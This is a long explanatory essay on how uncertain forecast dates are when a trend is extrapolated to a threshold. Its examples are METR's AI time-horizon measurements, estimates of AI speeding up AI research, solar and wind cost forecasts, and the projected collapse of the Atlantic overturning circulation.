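Another objection was that the model counted the acceleration twice. On top of the shrinking doubling times, it assumed that AI would speed up AI research, even in the version labelled exponential. When titotal ran that part backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of how much AI was helping researchers was 3% to 30%.

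Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, disagreed with much of it and accepted some points. The use of a curve with a pole was reasonably defensible, since the forecast followed the curve only up to a threshold and then switched to a different method. Lifland's revised model put a margin of error on the 10% and pushed the median date back by about two years, to around 2030 in the version he preferred. The next version, released in December 2025, was still sensitive to the shrinking of the doublings. When a reader turned the shrinking off, the model gave a date of 2042.

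By August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, had called this a huge weakness of the method. People disagreed strongly about how much the time horizon would accelerate, which could lead to vastly different dates. The group now gives most weight to a different proxy, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so it extrapolates the uplift minus 1.

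Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20 for the arrival of the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. The starting level is now the weak point. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04 as roughly the lowest possible uplift, and starting there adds 4.6 doublings and moves the date to 2030. The range of dates is still much smaller than the one the time horizon gave, and the curve has no pole unless the forecaster adds one.

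*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, but he had also lowered the threshold from three years of work to one. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's measurable predictions with events and found progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

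### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest case for a pole in AI rests on a feedback loop in which researchers use AI to build better AI, which then speeds up their work further. If each improvement shortens the time to the next, growth is faster than exponential for the same reason von Foerster gave for population. Here, the AI that is improving does the work directly.

The best evidence on whether this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which tests AI systems independently of their developers, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, a leading AI company. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

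Most of the figures here come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Using an index that combines many tests into one score, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

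Doubling the pace of improvement is a large change, but it does not produce a pole on its own. Steady exponential improvement is a straight line on this index, so doubling the pace makes the line twice as steep. If the slope then stays constant, AI is on a faster exponential. A pole requires the slope to keep rising as AI improves.

How soon the pole would come can be worked out from the pace. Suppose progress is now m times as fast as before. The last year's progress would once have taken m years. If the same amount of progress again takes 1/m as long as it just did, and so on each time, the remaining wait is

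1/m + 1/m² + 1/m³ + … = 1/(m − 1) years.

| New pace (m) | Source of the figure | Wait | Pole date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 10 years | late 2036 |
| 1.3 | low end of METR's overall judgement | 3.3 years | early 2030 |
| 1.4 | models from all developers | 2.5 years | spring 2029 |
| 2 | METR's overall estimate | 1 year | late 2027 |
| 3 | high end of METR's overall judgement | 6 months | spring 2027 |

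Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, likewise concludes that a naive extrapolation with compounding implies superintelligence within a year. The compounding is the weak part, because these dates all depend on one observed change of pace repeating indefinitely. If the pace instead doubled once every calendar year, progress would become extremely fast but would never become infinite at a finite date.

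The size of the change also depends on where the earlier period ends. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that when Anthropic split its own data at the release of Opus 4.5, the later slope was 1.86 times the earlier one. With the split at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it was 4.28 times. The later split leaves a much shorter record, dominated by a single exceptional model, Claude Mythos Preview. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the unreleased models METR included rule out a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, which the public models alone could support.

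Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than they normally should. Its researchers had better information than anyone else outside Anthropic, which is a good reason to take the estimate seriously, but readers cannot tell how far the hidden evidence supports a continuing acceleration rather than only the doubling so far.

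The AI Futures team changed its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. All the forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The term means that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their extrapolations give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

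In August they judged that events were moving more slowly than in *AI 2027*, but by November they thought the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of it. The comparisons don't conflict, because they use different measures. They show that a forecast can overestimate the pace of change on most of its published numbers while underestimating it on the one that matters most for what comes next.

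### What could weaken the feedback

Suppose that each doubling in the quality of AI software multiplies the effective research effort by a, and makes the following doubling b times as hard. The time for each doubling then changes by the factor

q = b/a.

If research effort rises by 50% and difficulty by 30%, q is 1.3/1.5, or about 0.87. Each doubling is then shorter than the last, and the curve reaches its pole after about 7.5 times the length of the first doubling. If effort rises by 30% and difficulty by 50%, q is about 1.15 and each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI is helping more and more. Whether there is a pole therefore depends on a small difference between two quantities, and nobody has measured either of them well.

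Cotra explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than double the labour. Better AI comes from larger training runs as well as better software, so doubling overall progress may require software to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, and the two- to threefold improvement takes four to nine times as much labour. Because the easier ideas are found first, she estimates that the figure today is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report twelve. The human workforce cannot grow fast enough to supply the extra labour, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the faster pace.

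Computing power may already have done more of the work than METR's 80% suggests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly become faster has a strong incentive to give them more computers. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing^0.45.

Doubling progress with labour alone requires a 3.5-fold rise in labour. If computing doubles too, labour only has to double. In that case, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is under half. The argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do. METR found that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but computing for experiments is a separate budget. If Tadepalli is right, the feedback depends partly on data centres, which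 take far longer to build than software takes to copy.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reads the same evidence differently. He assumes that only labour growth has accelerated, and argues that a doubling of progress without a matching rise in computing rules out the strictest view, which implies that a shortage of computers would already have stopped the speed-up. He still thinks such a shortage could slow progress later. Some new methods may also work only in very large training runs, so researchers would have to wait for bigger computers to find them. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A year is a large part of the time left on a curve that reaches infinity in late 2027, but the finding does not rule out a bottleneck in 2028.

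Davidson became much more confident that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. If the feedback is too weak to keep progress accelerating, he still expects automation to make it two to three times faster, and he doubts that people could handle even that speed.

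## Working out how uncertain the date is

For an exponential trend, a forecaster can calculate the range around a crossing date with a few formulas. These show that the late end of the range is usually much less certain than the early end.

### From a straight line to a range of dates

The forecaster fits the line y = a + bt to the logarithms of the measurements. If c is the logarithm of the threshold, the crossing date is

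t* = (c − a)/b.

Both a and b are estimates, and because calculating the date involves dividing by the slope, an error in the slope can delay the date by much more than it can bring it forward. If the true slope is 50% lower than the fitted one, the time to the threshold doubles, but if it is 50% higher, the time shrinks by only a third.

When the errors are small, the variance of the date is approximately

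(s/b)² × [1/n + (t* − tm)²/S].

Here s is the typical scatter of the measurements around the line, n is their number, tm is their average date, and S is the sum of their squared distances from tm. Dividing s by b converts the scatter into years. The last term grows with distance from tm because the fitted line pivots around the middle of the data, so a small error in its slope becomes a large error far away.

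Suppose a quantity doubles every two years, the measurements scatter around the trend line by half a doubling, and the threshold is ten doublings above the line's latest point. The line then reaches the threshold in 20 years. With ten yearly measurements, s/b is one year, S is 82.5 and the crossing is 24.5 years from the middle of the data. The typical error in the date is √(0.1 + 24.5²/82.5), or about 2.7 years.

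A symmetric interval built from that figure has the wrong shape. The British statistician Edgar Fieller devised a better one for ratios of two estimates. His method tries every possible date t and keeps those at which the true line could plausibly be at the threshold:

(a + bt − c)² ≤ q² s² × [1/n + (t − tm)²/S].

For 95% confidence, q is about 2 in a long series and larger in a short one. The table gives the range of waits for the same trend and threshold, in years from the last measurement.

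| Yearly measurements | Symmetric approximation | Fieller's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 to 22 | 18 to 23 |
| 10 | 14 to 26 | 15 to 28 |
| 5 | −2 to 42 | 9 to no upper end |

With five measurements, the symmetric interval starts two years before the last measurement, when the quantity was still a thousand times smaller than the threshold. Fieller's interval starts at a sensible date but has no upper end, because the five points are too noisy to rule out, at 95% confidence, that the quantity is not growing and so will never reach the threshold. In general, Fieller's interval has an upper end only if the slope is more than q standard errors from zero.

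These ranges are for the date when the trend line crosses, and a single system can cross earlier or later than the line. They also rely on the measurements scattering independently around the line by similar amounts, which is doubtful for AI's time horizon, where some measurements are much less precise than others.

### Why a high R² says little about the date

Forecasters often support a trend line with its R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. Kurzweil prints it on his exponential fits. Modis objected that a steeply rising series and an almost flat line can have an R² of 1.000, because the correlation depends only on whether the two rise together. He preferred the sum of squared differences between curve and data. His example is a little unfair, since least-squares fitting would never produce the flat line.

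A bigger problem, which also affects Korotayev's milestones, is that almost any data with a strong trend gives a high R². Running totals are the worst case. Suppose a factory makes about 100 machines a year, give or take 30, and its output never grows. After 20 years, a straight line fits the cumulative total with an R² of about 0.996. An exponential fitted to the logarithms of the same totals still has an R² of about 0.87 and gives a doubling time of 5.4 years, even though annual output hasn't grown. The US oil production data that Modis's logistic curve fitted closely was also a running total.

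In a running total, one unusually good year raises every later figure, so successive errors resemble each other, but Fieller's formula assumes that they are independent. If each year's error carries over 80% of the previous one, the true uncertainty in the slope of a long series is about three times what the standard formula gives. Tripling the errors in the ten-measurement example widens the interval from 15–28 years to 9–98 years.

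Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed in 1974 that two series that wander independently can look strongly related in a regression. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026), a study of the currency's price, gives this as its reason for testing causes on the changes from one period to the next instead of the levels. A forecaster can also use changes instead of levels for a technology trend, which leads to a different model of the errors.

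### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

In the usual model, progress follows a fixed line and each measurement misses it by a random amount e:

y(t) = y0 + μt + e(t).

A bad year has no effect on the next one. The alternative is a random walk with drift, in which each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

The drift μ is the average yearly growth in the logarithm, and the shocks n have a typical size σ. A random walk allows for delays that carry forward, such as when a new factory opens a year late and everything that depends on it is late too.

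After an unusually good year, a forecaster who assumes the fixed line expects the quantity to fall back towards it, while one who assumes the random walk extends the trend from the new level. Under the random walk, shocks accumulate, so the forecaster's errors keep growing the further ahead they forecast, even if they know the drift exactly.

On a random walk, the crossing date is the first time the walk covers the distance L to the threshold, measured in natural logarithms. If the steps are small and frequent, this waiting time has an inverse Gaussian distribution:

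f(t) = L / (σ√(2πt³)) × exp(−(L − μt)² / (2σ²t)).

The wait until the trend closes the gap has a mean of L/μ, the same as on a line without noise, and a variance of Lσ²/μ³. L is the natural log of the gap, so a thousandfold gap makes it ln 1,000, or 6.91. If the quantity doubles every two years, its log grows by an average of 0.347 a year, which is μ. With σ at 0.3, a typical year's shock multiplies or divides the quantity by about 1.35. The mean wait is then 20 years, with a standard deviation of about 4 years.

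That calculation treats the drift as known, but the drift is estimated from ten yearly changes. The standard error of that estimate is 0.3/√10, or about 0.095, which is more than a quarter of the drift.

| What the calculation allows for | Approximate 95% range of the wait |
|---|---|
| Future shocks, with the drift known | 13 to 29 years |
| An estimated drift, with no future shocks | 13 to 44 years |
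| Both | 11 to 50 years |
| Both, with σ also estimated from the ten changes | 11 to 60 years |

The late end of the range shifts by three decades, while the early end hardly changes. With the same growth rate and threshold, ten measurements scattered slightly more widely around a fixed line gave a range of 15 to 28 years. The error model therefore affects the range more than most of the choices that forecasters argue about.

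Because the drift is estimated, the average wait is also useless as a summary. If there is even a small chance that the drift is zero or negative, the crossing may never happen, and the average is infinite. The forecaster should give the median instead.

### Testing the error models on old technologies

The best evidence on which model to use comes from hindcasts, in which researchers make forecasts using only the data available at some past date and compare them with what happened next. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws this way on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data on costs and production. For each starting year, the researchers fitted each law to the earlier data and forecast all the later costs.

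Wright's law and a generalized Moore's law did best. Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft, relates cost to the total number of units ever made. The generalized Moore's law has cost falling exponentially with time. They performed almost equally well because production usually grew exponentially, which makes the two laws nearly equivalent. A law that combined them fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as those between the remaining laws.

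The square root of the logarithmic error grew steadily, by about 2.5% a year, so the error itself grew by more each year. From data ending in 2009, the exponential law forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These ranges show the expected error, not 95% limits. At the forecast rate of decline, an error of a factor of five in the 2030 cost would shift the date at which solar reaches a given price by about 15 years.

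Nagy and colleagues used fixed lines. Solar prices had risen shortly before 2009, so their forecast started with an abrupt drop back to the trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, switched to a random walk with drift, which gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods. They also had a formula for how large the errors should be. If the forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

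σ² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

where σ is estimated from the same m changes. The τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks and the τ²/m from the error in the drift. The two are equal when τ = m, so a forecast that looks further ahead than its data reach back suffers more from a poorly known slope than from future surprises. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the typical error is 14σ with five yearly changes, 9σ with ten and 6σ with thirty.

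To test this, Farmer and Lafond took 53 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen. They estimated each technology's drift from five yearly changes and made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all. They divided each forecast error by the technology's own σ so that they could pool errors from technologies as different as memory chips and polystyrene. Many of the forecasts overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 6,391 independent tests. Farmer and Lafond used simulated histories to allow for this.

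The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Farmer and Lafond explained the excess by letting each shock carry over partly into the next year. They needed a carry-over of 0.63 to match the errors, much higher than the roughly 0.25 they estimated directly from the cost records. Because they chose 0.63 to match the errors, the good fit is only a partial test of their explanation, though the same value did have to work at 20 different horizons. In the example with a known drift, a carry-over of 0.63 would raise the standard deviation of the wait from about 4 years to more than 5.

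Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have noisier trends. Across the 53 they studied, σ was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, μ. For a two-year doubling time that gives 0.28, so the σ of 0.3 in the worked example is about typical. Because noise rises with the rate of improvement, rapid progress does not make dates much more precise. The standard deviation of the wait is σ/μ times the square root of the mean wait, and σ/μ is close to 0.8 for fast technologies, whether they double every year or every two years.

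Longer records gave smaller errors, as expected if the drift stays constant. But the selection of technologies probably makes the errors look smaller than a real forecaster's would be. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not improved significantly over their whole record. One was nuclear power, which became more expensive, and a forecaster in its early days could not have known to leave it out. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024) lists biased data selection, overfitting and ad hoc assumptions among the common faults of energy forecasts.

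### How the solar forecast has done

Farmer and Lafond applied their method to solar panels using 33 yearly changes up to 2013, when panels cost $0.82 per watt. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year with a σ of 0.15. They concluded that the decline would very likely continue, but gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The median of their forecast for 2023 is about $0.30. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the actual 2023 figure at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in the 2013 dollars of the forecast. The forecast was slightly too high, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. One result this close to the middle of a wide range is weak evidence about whether the range has the right width. Forecasts for the same technology from neighbouring years add little evidence, because they mostly succeed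 or fail together.

They also calculated when solar would become cheaper than a hypothetical rival technology that cost a third as much in 2013 and on average did not get cheaper. Solar had an even chance of being cheaper in 2024. If the rival's price never changes at all, their formula gives solar a 5% chance of being cheaper in 2017, 72% in 2030 and 95% only in about 2060. Even with 33 years of data, the 95% date is about five times as far from 2024 as the 5% date is.

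Other tests found errors in opposite directions. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, progress beyond about 11 years tended to be slower than forecast, though they had less data that far ahead. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked earlier forecasts for six energy technologies against 2019 costs. The statistical models came closer than the experts, but every method underestimated progress for almost all six. Those technologies include some recent successes, so the result does not justify moving every forecast earlier.

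Getting the same date from Moore's law and Wright's law provides little more evidence than getting it from one of them. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when Moore's law gives a forecast that is too high, Wright's law usually does too, and by a similar amount.

### Progress that comes in jumps

Farmer and Lafond assumed that shocks follow a normal distribution, and found little sign in their forecast errors that extreme shocks were more common than that distribution predicts. But they studied average costs, and the most capable products may improve less smoothly. The date depends on those products if a single machine is enough to cross the threshold.

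M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, examined 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components. They tracked the level reached by the top 1% of products in each of 29 capabilities, such as memory clock speed, and counted a rise of more than 26% as a substantial advance. Of these advances, 78% were over within a year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, an average of 79% of the total gain came in the first year. Part of this pattern results from the way they measured progress, since they recorded the best level so far, which stays flat until something beats it.

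Jumps can make a date much less certain without changing the average rate of progress. Suppose a quantity improves only in tenfold jumps, which arrive at random about every 6.6 years. It still doubles every two years on average, and a thousandfold improvement, which takes three jumps, still takes 20 years on average. But the standard deviation of that wait is 11.5 years instead of 4. Most real jumps are presumably smaller than tenfold, which would reduce the effect.

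A short record can make σ look too small if it contains no large jump, or make the drift look too fast if it contains one. M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to predict advances in a larger set of 204 capabilities by adding data on competition between manufacturers and the mix of products on sale, but this did not improve on forecasts based only on the past record of the leading products.

### Dating the collapse of an ocean current

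Climate scientists have had a similar argument about the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm surface water north and return cold water at depth. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century if emissions continue on their current path.

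A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used the size and persistence of these fluctuations to calculate how far the circulation was from its tipping point. They fitted a straight line to that distance from 1924 onwards and extended it to zero, which gave 2057. A second method, which fitted their whole model to the data at once, gave 2065. They then simulated the model 1,000 times and repeated the estimate on each simulation, which produced a 95% interval of 2037 to 2109. Like the intervals for technology, it extends further after the estimated date than before it.

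Direct monitoring of the Atlantic circulation began only in 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen needed a proxy. They used sea surface temperatures in part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 and subtracted twice the average warming of the world's oceans, because that region warms faster. An earlier study had subtracted the average only once. When they subtracted it once as a check, the estimated collapse date moved to 2123, with an interval of 2075 to 2288. Subtracting it three times gave 2068.

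There was good reason to subtract twice the average, because the result best matched more direct estimates of the current for 1957 to 2004. But the date from the alternative proxy still lies outside the main proxy's 95% interval. That interval describes how much the estimate would vary if the proxy and the model were right.

Ben Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, argued that nobody can date a collapse from these records, even if one is approaching. One of their concerns was that the number of ocean measurements has changed greatly since 1870, and researchers have to fill the gaps. The method extrapolates the size of the recorded fluctuations, which can change with more complete coverage or a different way of filling gaps even when the ocean has not changed.

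The data window matters here too. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse of the Atlantic current in a detailed climate model, so they knew when it happened. The usual statistical warning signs gave different results depending on which stretch of time before the collapse they analysed. They proposed a physical indicator instead, the transport of fresh water at the southern edge of the Atlantic, which suggests that the real current is heading towards tipping.

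Estimates like the Ditlevsens' also assume one kind of transition, in which the stable state disappears as conditions slowly change. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) describes two others: a random disturbance can push the system out of its stable state, or conditions can change too fast for the system to keep up. The Ditlevsens acknowledged that either could happen, as could a partial collapse, and wrote that the true uncertainty is larger if their model is wrong.

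The critics have the better case about the date. Changing the proxy in a way that an earlier study would have supported moves the date by 58 years, and the published interval does not allow for that. An uncertain date does not make a collapse unlikely, and forecasters can still have good reason to worry about one. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, none of the climate models in the latest international assessment showed an abrupt collapse this century, but that finding carries less confidence than it did in earlier assessments.

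### What no interval contains

The calculation can include disagreement about the threshold. In the worked example with a known drift, the standard deviation of the wait was about 4 years. If the threshold is also uncertain by a typical factor of ten, that adds an independent error of 6.6 years and brings the total to nearly 8. A factor of ten is not excessive for estimates of the brain's computing power, since Carlsmith's main range spans a factor of 10,000. But this covers only uncertainty about where the threshold is, and the result is still meaningless if crossing it would not bring about the event.

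Choosing the wrong curve can cause a larger error, as the cost of wind power shows. Baumgärtner and Farmer split this cost into the turbine, which has become about 4% cheaper every year, and the rest of the installation, which has not become cheaper, so the total levels off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. They forecast $43 for wind in 2050 and $8 for solar, where both parts have been getting cheaper. An exponential fitted to the total cost of wind would give a date for reaching $25, possibly with a narrow interval, but in their forecast the cost never falls that low.

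The solar forecast also depends on the curve. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their deployment has to slow before then. If costs depend on the amount installed, as in Wright's law, the slowdown raises the 2050 forecast from $8 to between $12 and $15.

A forecaster can give each curve a probability and combine the resulting dates, but the probabilities rest mostly on judgement, and even a small one can greatly change the result. If there is a 10% chance that growth levels off below the threshold, the 95% interval for the date has no upper end, however precisely the data determine the slope.

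## A full example: the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon is a good series for working through the whole method. The measurements are public, statisticians have examined them in detail, and enough time has passed to compare two rival projections with later models. The time horizon also compares machines with people more directly than chip prices do, because it expresses an AI's ability in hours of human work.

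### From human hours to a trend line

METR starts by timing people on self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can score each attempt as a success or a failure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are skilled professionals who have about five years' experience on average and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts.

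Each AI model then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, on which the chance of success, p, falls as the length of the task, t, rises:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls away on longer tasks. The length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is

h × (1/4)^(1/β).

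For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h was 12 hours and the 80% horizon was a little over one hour, so β was about 0.6. The same curve gives this model a 70% chance of completing a three-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour one. The last step is to fit a trend line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons against their release dates.

The 50% success rate is an average over many tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people rather than how long an AI spends on them. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

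Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes. A work month of 167 hours is 179 times as long, or about 7.5 doublings. At seven months each, those doublings would take until about July 2029, which is within the predicted five years.

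When METR announced the result, it explained that it chose task length as a proxy because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. The length of a task should therefore be a good predictor of whether they can do it. METR also wrote that the models of the time could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant, and that the link between the measure and real-world impact was unclear.

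### Three slopes, six dates

In January 2026, METR revised the measure. It enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, and re-tested 14 models. The doubling time now depended heavily on the year the data started. It was 196 days using data from 2019 onward, 131 days from 2023 onward and 89 days from 2024 onward.

The most capable model in the revision was Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes and a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Growing from 320 minutes to a work month takes 4.97 doublings, and growing to a work year of 2,000 hours takes 8.55. The dates in the table are calculations, not METR's forecasts. The ends of each range assume that Opus 4.5's true horizon was at the low or high end of its interval.

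| Doubling time | Work month (167 hours) | Range | Work year (2,000 hours) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (from 2019) | July 2028 | Dec 2027 to Jan 2029 | June 2030 | Nov 2029 to Dec 2030 |
| 131 days (from 2023) | Sept 2027 | Apr 2027 to Jan 2028 | Dec 2028 | July 2028 to Apr 2029 |
| 89 days (from 2024) | Feb 2027 | Oct 2026 to May 2027 | Dec 2027 | Sept 2027 to Mar 2028 |

Changing the starting year moves the work-month date by 17 months and the work-year date by 30. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5's horizon is more than four times the bottom, but that is only 2.1 doublings. This uncertainty therefore moves the date by 6 to 14 months in total, whichever threshold the forecaster chooses.

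These ranges leave out the uncertainty in the slope. METR's interval for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which by itself gives a range of May 2027 to February 2028 for the work-month date and May 2028 to September 2029 for the work-year date. METR gave no interval for the 89-day doubling time, which is based on the fewest models.

Long and short windows both have weaknesses. METR could not re-test the oldest models, so the 196-day figure combines old measurements with new ones. More importantly, it averages the present pace with that of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which developers trained very differently. But estimates from short windows can change quickly. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far. Five months later, METR's figure for the two years combined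 was 89 days.

Part of that change came from the tasks. The doubling time from 2023 was 165 days on the old set and 131 on the new one. The new tasks lowered the horizon of the first GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised that of Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 320, so the same two models were 6.5 doublings apart instead of 5.7. With the old tasks, the middle projection for a work month would have been March 2028 instead of September 2027. METR thinks the new set is better overall, but says that it chose the tasks without rigid criteria and that they probably follow a slightly different trend.

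Forecasters must also choose a level of reliability. METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, but Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth as long as its 50% horizon, which puts it nearly three and a half doublings behind. A forecaster who wants an AI that succeeds at month-long tasks 80% of the time should therefore add about ten months to the fastest projection and fifteen to the middle one.

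### How much the readings can bear

The result for Opus 4.6 was the first sign that the measure was nearing its upper limit. In January, Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative, but didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The top of the interval was now more than twelve times the bottom, a gap of 3.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, starting from Opus 4.6 brings the work-month date forward from September to June 2027, but widens its range from nine months to sixteen.

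The interval is so wide because the model succeeded at most of the tasks and few hard ones were left. No task was longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that readings above 16 hours, a tenth of a work month, were unreliable.

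In March 2026, METR published a modelling note on how much the results depended on the analysis. METR had just removed an erroneous extra term that made every success curve too shallow, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction for Opus 4.5 would delay the dates in the table by a third of a doubling time, or one to two months.

The note also found that passing more easy tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. The curve's formula treats failure on a very easy task as almost impossible, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Recalculating as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9.

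Other reasonable choices mostly lowered the horizon too. The last column converts each reduction into a delay at 131 days per doubling.

| Change in the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Delay in the crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Another shape of success curve | up to 35% lower | up to 2.7 months |
| Only tasks kept private | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | 3.2 months |
| Correcting for noise in the human times | perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0 to 60% | 2.2 months, possibly 0 to 5.7 |
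| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower | about 1 month |

The private tasks matter because a developer could have trained its model on the public ones. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR suspects that the difference only reflects how much a few tasks can change the result. The correction for noise is needed more generally because the task lengths are imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the guessed lengths within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to have overestimated lengths, which makes the models that can complete them look more capable than they are.

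These delays are short because the calculation keeps the slope the same. But most of these problems affect the strongest models more than the older ones, so correcting them would also flatten the trend line. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was 40% lower than estimated and GPT-4's estimate was correct, there were 5.8 doublings between them instead of 6.5, and each took 13% longer. The delay in reaching a horizon of one work year then grows from three months to eight.

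*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), an independent analysis, accounted for uncertainty in the human times when estimating the horizons and doubling times, instead of treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

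This pattern helps a forecaster, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the slope. A factor of 2.3 moves the date by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the middle rate. The check could not rule out one bias that would change the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to those for easy ones, and the true horizon has been growing faster than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

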